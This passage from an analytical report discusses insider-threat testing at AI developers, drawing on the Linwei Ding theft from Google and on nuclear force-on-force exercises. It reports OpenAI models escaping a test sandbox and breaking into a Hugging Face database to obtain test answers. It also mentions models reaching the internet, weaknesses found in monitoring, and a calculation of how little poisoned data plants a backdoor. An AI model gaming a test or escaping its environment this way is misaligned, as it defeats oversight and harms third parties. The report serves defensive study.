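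Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further. The company recommends that even the highest level of access give a malicious employee little help in causing a catastrophe, and that controls apply to everyone, including the chief executive. It also recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, whose benchmark includes occasional integrity testing of employees. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations if its competitors don't.

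A control that binds the chief executive would be hard to test, because the chief executive would normally approve the exercise. The company's board or an outside body would have to authorise a test in which someone used the chief executive's account to request the weights.

### What other developers have published

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The paper found that commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal audit, the department that could check whether a security test took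 place and whether anyone fixed the problems it found.

These scores measure what companies have committed to in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that what companies do may differ, so a company with a low score might still run insider exercises.

Some of the published statements cover insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards that withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. It also cites Google DeepMind's framework, which gives examples of protections for internal uses where a model might undermine human control. In that case, the possible insider is the AI. Neither passage commits the company to a test with employee-level access.

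Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing details of vetting, monitoring and access rules would help a malicious insider, and that companies rarely publish penetration test reports for the same reason. This justifies keeping the testers' route secret, but it's a weaker reason not to disclose that an exercise took place, who ran it, what kind of employee the testers imitated and whether the company has fixed the problems.

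### What the laws require

Delaney and colleagues report that signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of a company's systems or commit sabotage. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. They can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while other companies must show compliance some other way. The results of an insider exercise would be strong evidence that a signatory provides the required protection.

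California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical text on this subject. Both require developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and to review whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively in-house. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, SB 53 is already in force and the RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards, so neither requires an insider exercise, though a developer could use one as evidence that its safeguards work.

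Under both laws, a company must follow the plan it publishes. In Illinois, SB 315 will add third-party audits from January 2028. Transformer reports that the auditors will check whether companies follow their plans, but not whether the plans are good. An insider exercise is therefore optional until a company writes it into its plan, after which auditors can check whether the company runs it.

This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. If a developer promises that an outside team will test its defences every year with a researcher's credentials, and then skips a year, an auditor can easily show that it broke its promise. In California, Stelling and colleagues note, violating its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million. A developer that promises security testing "as appropriate" could go years without an insider exercise and give an auditor no grounds to object. Uncertainty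 over what legally counts as a violation in California makes the vague promise even safer for the company.

New York has the clearest opportunity to change this. Its Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations under the RAISE Act. According to Transformer, these could specify what companies must put in their reports. California has less leverage. Developers there file quarterly reports on internal use with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, where a single adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but lawmakers dropped that requirement after companies opposed it.

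A regulator that wanted to require insider exercises would also need to define one, since half an hour of phishing could otherwise qualify. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the field's needs with help from more than 20 leaders and experts. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness but weren't in the top ten for importance. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, and Irregular staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The ranking still comes partly from people who would profit from it, but a specification is needed regardless of the ranking, because without one an auditor can't tell a serious exercise from a token one.

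### A confidential report to regulators

Delaney and colleagues propose a single report that would satisfy the California, New York and EU rules. In the part on insiders, the company would give evidence on whether an insider would have the means and motive to cause a catastrophe and the opportunity to do it undetected. It would send this part to regulators in a confidential annex.

Delaney and colleagues propose penetration tests of insider scenarios as evidence about opportunity, including some in which a foreign intelligence service helps the insider. They argue that a company's claim that its controls leave insiders no opportunity is strongest when adversarial testing regularly confirms it. Their evidence on motive consists of vetting procedures, security violations and the number of people flagged as concerning. They don't propose staged bribes, which would measure motive more directly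 but would raise more of the employment and privacy problems they mention.

Staff may have access to versions of a model without the usual safety filters, which could help a malicious employee write attack software or plan a theft. A tester imitating someone with this access should have it too.

Under the proposal, a company that leaves out a category of evidence, such as insider tests, should explain why. It would report at least every three months but could cite recent expensive tests instead of repeating them. If something significantly invalidated its argument for safety, it would have 14 days to submit a comprehensive update. An exercise in which a tester reached the marker unnoticed would presumably trigger this requirement. The company would then have to disclose a weakness that might take months to fix, which is another argument for keeping the annex confidential. The requirement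 might also make managers less willing to commission difficult tests, unless regulators treated a company that found its own flaws more leniently than one that hadn't looked.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used non-public material from Anthropic to review the section on automated R&D in the company's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that it didn't think the section adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. rud.is reports that a METR staff member also tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

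Preparing material for an outside evaluator can uncover problems, because the company has to check that it is handing over everything. After incidents in which its models had reached the internet during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in July 2026. The following month, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, and the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

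An evaluator who worked inside a developer for months would need accounts, documents and probably a badge, much like a tester with employee-level access. But the evaluator would be there to check whether the company's claims about its models and safeguards are true, and staff would know this. Unlike a covert test, such work would provide almost no evidence about whether the company can detect a malicious insider, since nobody should raise an alarm when an authorised visitor reads documents the company agreed to share.

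The two roles could still support each other. An evaluator could read the rules of engagement before an exercise, compare the testers' log with the defenders' alerts, and later check whether the company had fixed the problems. This would address the weakness of a test whose results only the company sees. But embedded evaluators would themselves be insiders, and a foreign service might find it easier to recruit one of them than a member of the security team. The company would therefore have to vet and monitor them, and a thorough exercise would include a tester with an evaluator's account.

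### Warnings that executives ignored

An exercise that ends when somebody raises the alarm doesn't test whether the organisation will act on it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report of 29 September, OpenAI didn't act on a warning from two employees. They emailed top executives to say they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives told them that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

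Months later, Transformer reports, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The database held the answers to the test. The New York Times reporters saw the employees' messages. According to an AI-generated summary on The Straits Times' page, OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The emails show that executives were warned about monitoring. It's less clear that heeding the warning would have prevented the break-in, since that depends on what the employees asked for and whether it covered the test that went wrong.

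The warning was about a weakness rather than a suspicious colleague, but both kinds of report need someone with authority to act on them. A control team could test this by not intervening after someone reports a staged approach, and recording who received the report, what they did and how long they took. The exercise would then measure the time from report to action as well as the time to detection.

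A staged approach would be an easy case, however. Blocking a fake recruiter requires no sacrifice from the company, while OpenAI's employees were raising a concern that might have delayed a product. A company could handle the first kind of report perfectly and ignore the second. A harder test would start with a real flaw the red team had found in the safeguards for an upcoming launch. An employee working with the control team would report it through the normal channel, and the control team would see whether anyone delayed the launch to fix it. Executives who knew about the exercise would probably respond well, so the board would have to approve this part without telling them. The board would also have to set a date for the control team to reveal the flaw regardless, so that the company doesn't launch with a flaw its own testers know about.

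Fake reports may also lead managers who suspect a drill to take the next real warning less seriously. The control team needs to protect the anonymity and legal rights of employees who raise genuine concerns during the exercise. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update to its anti-retaliation policy that added channels for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and a way to ask about a possible breach informally. An exercise could check whether employees know these channels exist and whether anyone responds.

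### A proposal for government-run exercises

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls for the US government to run exercises at AI companies like Eligible Receiver 97, a classified Defense Department exercise held in 1997. In that exercise, a National Security Agency red team simulated coordinated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. The red team's success exposed weaknesses across the government and helped bring about what became US Cyber Command.

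Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned with tampering than theft. An attacker might degrade a model or train it to serve the attacker secretly, for example by writing insecure code whenever it recognises an American customer. The attacker would first get into the company's systems by hacking, stealing credentials or using an insider, and then corrupt the model's training. Few teams are expert in both stages, so Banerjee and Aarne would have teams from the intelligence agencies try to reach training data and computing clusters. Private firms that specialise in attacking AI models would get some level of access and try to corrupt a model.

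For an insider exercise, tampering changes what counts as success. A limit on outgoing data does nothing against an employee who adds data, and the amount needed may be tiny. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, regardless of size. Banerjee and Aarne apply this to a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. If each document has about 1,150 tokens and the company's filters remove 99.9% of the malicious text, an attacker would have to supply

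250 × 1,150 ÷ 0.001 ≈ 290 million tokens

which is about 0.0003% of the training data. The calculation assumes that a result from models of up to 13 billion parameters holds for one with 5 trillion, which nobody has shown. But an employee who could add text after the filtering stage would need only the original 250 documents. The equivalent of a marker file would be a few harmless, labelled documents, and the exercise would measure whether anybody noticed them before training began.

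Banerjee and Aarne would run these attacks on a replica of the training system, because corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars. They aren't sure a replica is realistic enough. The first rounds would give testers full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, and later rounds would remove these advantages to show how much access an attacker needs to succeed. If testers succeeded with an administrator's account and a researcher's account but failed with a contractor's, the company would know which jobs need closer supervision. The later rounds would need new testers to imitate an attacker who starts with less, because the original testers would remember what they had learned.

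The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in the second year. By the third year, the government could make it compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or designated as critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the government should lead because its agencies have decades of experience with foreign spies and insider threats, while company security teams have limited resources and must keep up with rapid product development.

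Eligible Receiver 97 is a limited precedent for testing AI developers. The Defense Department could order its own units to take part, but it would need a private company's consent, at least while participation is voluntary. The 1997 testers also used publicly available tools, so the exercise offers little guidance on how to simulate a trusted employee. Intelligence officers testing an AI developer would learn trade secrets and perhaps flaws that could be useful for spying on the company's foreign customers. A company with many customers abroad might refuse for that reason alone.

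Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results to keep attackers from using them as a guide, and share anonymised lessons among the participating companies. The government would then know how secure each company was, but the public wouldn't. Classification could also slow down repairs, since the engineers who have to fix a flaw may not hold the clearance needed to read about it.

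## The Google theft by Linwei Ding, rewritten as an exercise

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI data centres to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets. The court documents and trial testimony are detailed enough that a company could recreate the theft as an exercise, with a separate objective for each control that failed.

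### What he took

According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. His job allowed him to read confidential documents about the chips, the machines and the programs that coordinate them. He took design documents, not model weights, so RAND's limits on data leaving the weight servers would not have stopped him.

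Ding stole the files without hacking, by copying text into the notes app on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading them. According to The Wire China's report on the trial, the first batch, on 21 May 2022, contained 129 files, and the total eventually exceeded 14,000 pages. In June 2022 Rongshu, a Beijing startup, offered him the post of chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and he later told investors that it could replicate Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

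### The controls he passed

Google had several controls relevant to Ding's theft. It ran software to spot confidential data leaving its network, and it logged uploads to services such as Google Drive. It also combined badge scans with the network addresses of employees' logins to alert the security team if someone appeared to be in two places at once.

The data-loss software missed the files because of how Ding had copied them. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that the copying removed details the software relied on, such as the author's name and the folder a document came from. The logs did record the uploads, but they also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day across the company. If each of Ding's files counts as one event, his share over the 346 days of copying was about one in

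6,000,000 × 346 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2 million

An alarm that wrongly flagged only one event in 10,000 would have given analysts 600 innocent cases a day.

The location check failed later, in December 2023, when Ding was in China looking for investors. An intern scanned his badge at the office on the 4th, 6th and 8th to make it look as if he was there, and Google didn't flag the mismatch between the scans and his laptop's location. The intern testified that Ding hadn't told her he was raising money for a startup, and that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google told staff to return to the office. She knew the scans were deceptive but had an ordinary explanation for them, so she had little reason to suspect theft.

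### How Google found out

By 8 December 2023, Google's security team had noticed one upload, the 66 files that Ding sent from China to a second personal account on 2 December. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, which made the team suspect that he was changing jobs and might poach colleagues. The earlier batch of 129 files had raised no alarm, so the number of files was probably not what alerted the team.

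Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding by video at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding didn't seem to be in the office. Ding's badge had been scanned at the office that same day, but Google didn't discover the false scans until the end of the month. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement saying he had deleted all of Google's confidential information. Fuller then closed the case.

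Three weeks later someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investor event in Beijing on 24 November. Google searched his network history and found the 2022–23 uploads, which had been in its logs all along. It suspended his account within an hour of the tip but didn't lock his laptop until the next morning, and by then he had deleted thousands of PDFs from it. He had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

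### Verdict and sentence

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those counts in August. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

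The trade secret convictions remained. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought didn't fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

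The partial acquittal affects whom the testers should imitate. On the judge's reading, Ding was an employee trying to get rich from his own startup, without an intelligence service behind him. A tester playing him therefore needs no access or help beyond what the job provides, and a company that misses this tester should not expect to catch one with more support.

### Setting up the exercise

The tester should be an engineer who volunteers to use their own account and has worked at the company for a few years, as Ding had before his first upload. The control team shouldn't tell the tester's manager about the exercise, because the manager is one of the people who might notice something.

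The control team writes perhaps 200 fictitious design documents to stand in for trade secrets and stores them among the real ones with the same permissions and labels. The tester copies only the fictitious ones and sends them to an outside account that the control team owns. No real documents leave the company, but the upload looks like a real theft in the logs.

Some of the markers should be trivial documents labelled confidential. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers told the jury he had taken wrongly labelled files, including an image of a cartoon. If over-labelling is common, analysts will learn to ignore alerts based on labels, and the exercise should reveal whether they do. The control team also needs to decide beforehand which markers count as serious losses. Ding's lawyers disputed what he had been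 proven to have stolen even after the guilty verdict, saying the jury had not found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets proven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026).

Each objective corresponds to a control that failed or worked only partly at Google. The score is 0 if nobody in the company notices, 1 if somebody notices but the response falls short, and 2 if the response uncovers what the tester has done or stops it. The last column gives the real case's score on the same scale.

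| Control | What the tester does | Who could notice | Score in Ding's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-loss software | Uploads a marker copied without its identifying details | The analyst who receives the alert | 0: no alert for the 2022–23 files |
| Upload logs | Uploads a batch of markers every month | An analyst who adds up uploads over many months | 0: nobody examined the history |
| Location check | Works elsewhere while the badge is scanned at the office | Security staff who compare the two locations | 0: Google missed the mismatch |
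| Reporting by colleagues | Asks a colleague to scan the badge | The colleague, or anyone who sees it | 0: the intern agreed |
| Ban on competing work | Appears on a public web page as head of a fictitious rival | The manager, or staff who search public sources | 0: an outsider reported it after five weeks |
| Investigation | Offers an innocent explanation and signs a false statement | The investigator | 1: Google saw the December upload but closed the case |
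| Cutting off access | Resigns, then deletes the copies from the laptop | The manager and the security team | 1: Google suspended the account before it locked the laptop |

A total of 2 out of 14 would be misleading, because the controls don't contribute equally to security. A single 2 in any of the first six rows could have ended the theft. The company learns more from the individual scores, the date somebody noticed, and the number of markers that had left by then.

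The row on colleagues needs the most care, because the colleague doesn't know about the exercise and may be junior. Ding's intern testified about him at a criminal trial. The control team could record that a colleague agreed to scan someone else's badge without recording the colleague's name, and treat the agreement as evidence about the workplace. If scanning other people's badges is normal there, disciplining one intern won't make the badge records reliable.

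### Testing the investigator

The investigation takes the least time to test because it doesn't require months of copying. The control team can add marker uploads to the tester's history, then arrange for the security team to receive an ordinary alert about a small, more recent upload. The control team then sees whether the investigator looks for the older uploads or accepts the tester's explanation.

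When Fuller questioned Ding on 8 December 2023, Ding's last upload from the main series was 220 days old. A search of the previous six months would have missed every document in that series. It might have found a video that Ding sent from his work computer to his personal account in August, in which, prosecutors alleged, he presented Google's technology as his own product. A marker uploaded a week before the test would therefore make it too easy. The control team can find out from the company's procedures how far back investigators normally search, and should place some uploads earlier than that.

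A full search wouldn't have needed new technology. Google had the records on 8 December but didn't find the uploads in them until around 29 December. Ding booked his flight and resigned between those dates.

### How long the exercise must run

According to the indictment, Ding's first forbidden act was the upload of 21 May 2022. Google discovered it on or about 29 December 2023, so the time to detection was 587 days. The discovery followed a tip from outside, without which it would have taken longer or might never have happened. Google noticed the December upload within six days.

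A two-week test would cover about 2% of the 587 days. Ding uploaded files in May, June and July 2022, so a tester keeping to his early pace would probably fit one batch into two weeks. Suppose the defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each monthly batch. They would fail nine two-week tests in ten, yet their chance of catching the same thief within a year would be

1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72

or 72%. The short test would make this defence look worse than it is. Squeezing a year's copying into two weeks would have the opposite effect, because the tester would upload files about 25 times as fast as Ding did. The alarm might go off, and the company would have learned that it can catch a thief in a hurry.

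The 72% figure holds only if each batch gives the defenders an independent chance to detect the theft, which may not have been true at Google. If copying removes the details the software looks for, it will miss the twelfth batch for the same reason it missed the first, and a longer test would not improve the odds of detection. Uploading a single marker would expose this weakness in a day.

So the exercise needs two parts. Quick checks of one rule at a time can run in the first week. The slow copying should run for about a year, close to the 346 days over which Ding uploaded files, and in any case for longer than the longest period over which the company's software adds up an employee's activity. If the software compares each month with the previous three, a two-week test ends before the software can make that comparison.

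A year of slow copying would take perhaps a few hours a month from an engineer who otherwise does their normal job. It is harder to keep the exercise secret while people on the control team change jobs. Several testers in different departments could work at the same time, since a single tester would produce only one result. Ding's traces stayed in the logs for 241 days, so after the last upload the control team should leave the markers there for some months to see whether a routine review finds them.

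Managers who can't wait a year could test the software alone by adding a year of upload records for a fictitious employee to a copy of the logs. They would know within hours whether the software flags that employee among millions of real events. This doesn't test whether an analyst would act on the alert, so it can't replace the year-long exercise.

### Departure and hiring

Ding's last weeks at Google warrant a separate test. Prosecutors presented evidence that he downloaded the stolen files to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He gave notice on 26 December, with his last day on 5 January. On 28 December he tried to open many internal documents, including some he had no permission to see.

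In a departure exercise, a tester who has been uploading markers for months hands in their notice. The control team records whether anybody reviews the past uploads before the tester's last day, whether the company reduces the tester's access, and how long it takes to lock every device after somebody raises the alarm. With ten days' notice, as in Ding's case, a review that starts after the exit interview comes too late.

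The same trial includes a parallel to the hiring stage, although the organisation deceived was an investor. When Ding applied to the startup programme MiraclePlus, he named a Google vice president as a referee. Prosecutors said he had set up the email account he supplied for the referee. A MiraclePlus intern emailed the account to request a call and received a friendly reply agreeing to one. It's unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus admitted him.

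An AI developer that checks references this way could hire the planted candidate Nevo described. To test for this, the red team could submit an application from a fictitious engineer whose referees all use addresses the red team controls. Recruiters would pass if they contacted a referee through the former employer, using contact details they had found themselves. The control team should end the test before the company signs a contract or creates any accounts, and tell the recruiters promptly, since they may be turning away real applicants to hold the post for the fictitious one.

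### The thieves nobody caught

Ding is a convenient model partly because he was easy to expose. He told investors from a stage in Beijing that he had built Google's platform. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other thieves do similar things, but not as blatantly.

Known cases probably overrepresent thieves like Ding, who advertised what they took. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one thief in five advertises, and that companies catch 90% of those who do and 10% of those who don't. Out of 100 thieves, they would catch 18 who advertised and 8 who kept quiet, so about 69% of recorded cases would involve advertising even though only 20% of thieves did it. A company that built its exercises from those records would mostly practise catching careless thieves.

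One partial remedy is to repeat the exercise without the mistakes. The second tester doesn't appear on a web page, ask a colleague to scan a badge, or upload anything that mentions other employees. The Beijing presentation and the December upload are the only two events known to have drawn the Google security team's attention to Ding. Without them, his resignation might still have prompted a review, but Google had not found the earlier uploads when the tip arrived three days after he resigned.

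Even with Ding's mistakes removed, the exercise still has the thief copy files the way he did. Court records don't include the methods of thieves who never reached court. To look for those methods, a company would do better to let its testers plan their own thefts, as MITRE's 150 volunteers did.

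## Security tests at the Y-12 nuclear plant and at US airports

The United States has tested the defences of its nuclear sites with mock armed attacks for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, has run them at power plants since 1991. The Department of Energy runs similar tests at the sites that make nuclear weapons, including the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

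These tests mainly measure whether armed guards can stop intruders, but they also involve insiders. The rules for power plants assume that attackers may have help from someone who works there. At Y-12, guards whose jobs gave them access to test material twice obtained it in advance.

### The attack a plant must be able to stop

The NRC sets a design-basis threat, which describes the attackers that a nuclear plant's defences must defeat, much as each of RAND's Security Levels does for AI developers. The federal regulation, in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed. They may arrive in one group or several, by land or water, with automatic weapons, explosives and enough knowledge to find the equipment they want to destroy. The threat also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The regulation does not specify the number of attackers.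 In the 1990s, according to Nuclear Engineering International, plants had to prepare for a team of three, helped by one insider who could pass on information but not join the assault.

The regulation now mentions insiders twice. The attackers may have inside help, either passive (providing information) or active (letting them in, disabling alarms or joining the fight). The regulation also lists "an internal threat" as a separate item, without elaborating.

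A mock attack can represent some of these insiders better than others. Organisers can simulate a passive insider just by briefing the mock attackers well. To simulate an active one, they need someone who really works at the plant to disable an alarm or open a door at the right moment. A mock assault is the wrong test for an employee who sabotages equipment alone, because that person might never meet an armed guard.

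### How a mock attack runs

The NRC calls these tests force-on-force exercises. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the 2025 procedure, which had two phases. Inspectors first toured the site, studied where the guards would be positioned, and played through attacks on a mock-up of the plant. With help from active-duty members of the military's special operations command, they wrote scenarios to probe possible weaknesses. A mock adversary force then carried out the scenarios with simulated weapons and explosives. The plant kept its normal guards on duty and used a second force to defend it in the exercise.

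The attackers have an information advantage. According to the NRC, inspectors give them the scenarios at the end of the planning week, and the attackers turn these into detailed mission narratives. Once the inspectors approve the narratives, the plant uses them to plan the exercise and the work of the controllers who supervise it. Some people at the plant therefore know the whole plan beforehand. They act as a control team, and the test is worthless if they tell the guards.

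The guards know that an attack is coming even if nobody leaks the plan, because the NRC notifies plants in advance. According to Power Magazine, this is partly for the safety of the people involved. Advance notice is sensible when people with real guns work nearby, but it means that the exercise measures how well a prepared force fights, not whether a guard on an ordinary night would notice something odd. The exercise largely leaves out time to detection, which matters most for an insider who works slowly.

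The choice of attackers has also been a problem. Before September 2001, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, plant operators assembled the attacking teams, which often included security officers. The NRC later moved to a standing team, but the nuclear industry contracts that team, as the NRC (2013) acknowledged. One of the contractors, Wackenhut, also supplied the guards at about half of the country's nuclear power plants. If its attackers had beaten its own guards, the company would have been embarrassed in front of a customer. Members of Congress and the public doubted that Wackenhut could test those plants objectively, and an NRC special inquiry examined whether the agency's staff had done enough to keep the tests credible.

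### What counts as failure

The attackers' objective is a target set, the smallest combination of equipment and operators' actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the pool that holds spent fuel. In 2025 the NRC sorted exercises into four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the plant's protective strategy successfully | 30 |
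| Marginal | The guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers reached part of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The plant failed to show that it could carry out its strategy | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something abnormal made the outcome impossible to judge | 0 |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspected 17 power plants and one fuel facility and planned two exercises at each. Bad weather cancelled two exercises and a government shutdown cancelled a third, which left 33. Eight exercises were ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year.

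Two failures in 33 exercises is a rate of 6%. If they were independent attempts of equal difficulty, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 18%. The rate doesn't measure the chance that a real attack would succeed, because the NRC designs the scenarios to find weak points, while the guards have the advantage of expecting the exercises.

The NRC may rule an exercise indeterminate if the guards win with methods that their training and the plant's strategy don't include. This protects against a plant passing with defences it doesn't normally use. An AI developer could adopt the same rule. For example, if its security team caught a tester by having an analyst read every log line by hand for a week, which it never normally does, the exercise would be indeterminate because the company would have learned nothing about its usual defences.

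Every ineffective exercise since 2018 led to a "green" finding, the lowest of the NRC's four grades of significance. According to the NRC, inspectors who find a deficiency stay on site until the plant has temporary protection in place, and the agency later reviews the plant's long-term fix.

### From running the exercises to watching them

Until the end of 2025, the NRC ran two exercises at each plant every three years. On 1 January 2026 it cut this to one and added a closer inspection of one of the exercises that each plant runs for itself every year. A month later, in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed going back to two exercises, both in a single visit, arguing that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack.

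The commissioners turned that part down. Their decision, the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), keeps one exercise per inspection but approves the staff's other main proposals:

- The NRC stops labelling exercises effective or ineffective, and a failed exercise no longer counts as a finding in itself.
- A plant may write its own scenario. The NRC still chooses the target, the route of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and must approve the result.

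After the current round of inspections ends in 2028, the NRC will only observe one exercise that the plant conducts. It also expects to stop providing the mock attackers and the laser equipment that records simulated hits.

In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes. He said that plants know their own buildings best, so involving them would make the scenarios more realistic, and that removing the labels would lead both sides to focus on what they can learn. The staff paper adds that the labels had caused disputes over planning, and that pauses and simulated explosions can distort the outcome.

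Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the future exercises to professional wrestling. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he argued that exercises run entirely by a plant's own managers and staff create a conflict of interest that violates the NRC's mandate from Congress. The law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations at least every three years and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence an exercise. The main legal question is whether watching a plant test itself meets that requirement. The NRC has until June 2028 to plan how the new arrangement will work.

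Groom has a point about the labels, because a plant that suffers when it fails has a reason to dispute the scenario or cheat. But the reform will leave no formal outcomes to count, so the staff expect to change the format of the annual report to Congress. The public may never again see a figure like the two failures of 2025, and outsiders would find it harder to notice a rise in failures.

The staff also plan to adopt a scoring method, still being developed by the industry, that limits how many of the attackers' possible capabilities a single scenario can combine. They argue that the limit will keep scenarios challenging but reasonable for a private guard force. It is unclear from the public papers whether inside help counts towards the limit. If it does, planners could leave it out to make room for another capability.

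Two less noticed changes affect insiders more directly. The NRC has had separate inspections, every three years and nominally lasting 24 hours each, of access authorisation, which decides whom a plant trusts inside unescorted, and of fitness for duty, which covers problems such as drug use. Both now become topics that inspectors may sample during a broader annual visit. The staff acknowledged that some areas might then not be inspected at regular intervals. Checks on how plants keep track of nuclear material, which could reveal a theft by an employee, change from every three years to "as needed". The new programme uses about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

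Vetting inspections check whether plants follow procedure. In 2025 the NRC completed 12 inspections of access authorisation and reported two findings, but did not publish how serious they were. These results suggest that plants mostly followed their vetting rules, but they don't show whether the rules would stop a planted employee, because nobody tried to plant one.

### The 2003 test that went too well

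Y-12 makes components for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. A live mock attack there cost between $50,000 and $85,000 in 2003, so planners used a computer to simulate attacks and staged only a few of them to check the simulation. They staged four on 26 June 2003. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), the simulation had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but the guards won all four.

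The site manager suspected a leak and called in the inspector general, the Department of Energy's internal watchdog. Investigators found that two of the participating guards, both employed by the site's security contractor, Wackenhut, had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. The two denied that this had influenced what they did or what they told the others. But when the investigators watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. Guards also told them that word of the order of the remaining targets had spread among them after the first attack. The inspector general concluded that nobody should rely on the results, which Y-12 had wanted as realistic data for its security plan.

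The manager became suspicious only because somebody had made a prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest guard force had a 20% chance of winning each attack it was expected to lose. The chance of winning both would be

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4%, which is low enough to justify an inquiry. Without the simulation, four wins out of four would have looked like good news. The control team in an insider exercise can get the same protection cheaply by writing down beforehand which steps it expects the defenders to miss. If the security team then catches the tester at the very step where the company has no alarm, the control team should ask how.

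### Two decades of alleged cheating

The investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at Oak Ridge. Several said that since the mid-1980s, under a succession of contractors, managers had been telling guards which building and wall the attackers would target, what they were after and whether they would create a diversion. In late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly learned all this and the exact number of attackers about three weeks ahead, and made special plans.

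Guards and managers also gained an advantage without a leaked plan. A guard would follow the mock attackers while they toured the site to prepare. Managers replaced weaker guards with the best ones. They also armed the relief guards, who normally covered for colleagues at physical training or medical appointments, and kept them on standby, which could add six or seven defenders. To disable the laser gear that registers a fatal shot, some guards had removed its batteries, inserted them backwards or smeared the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

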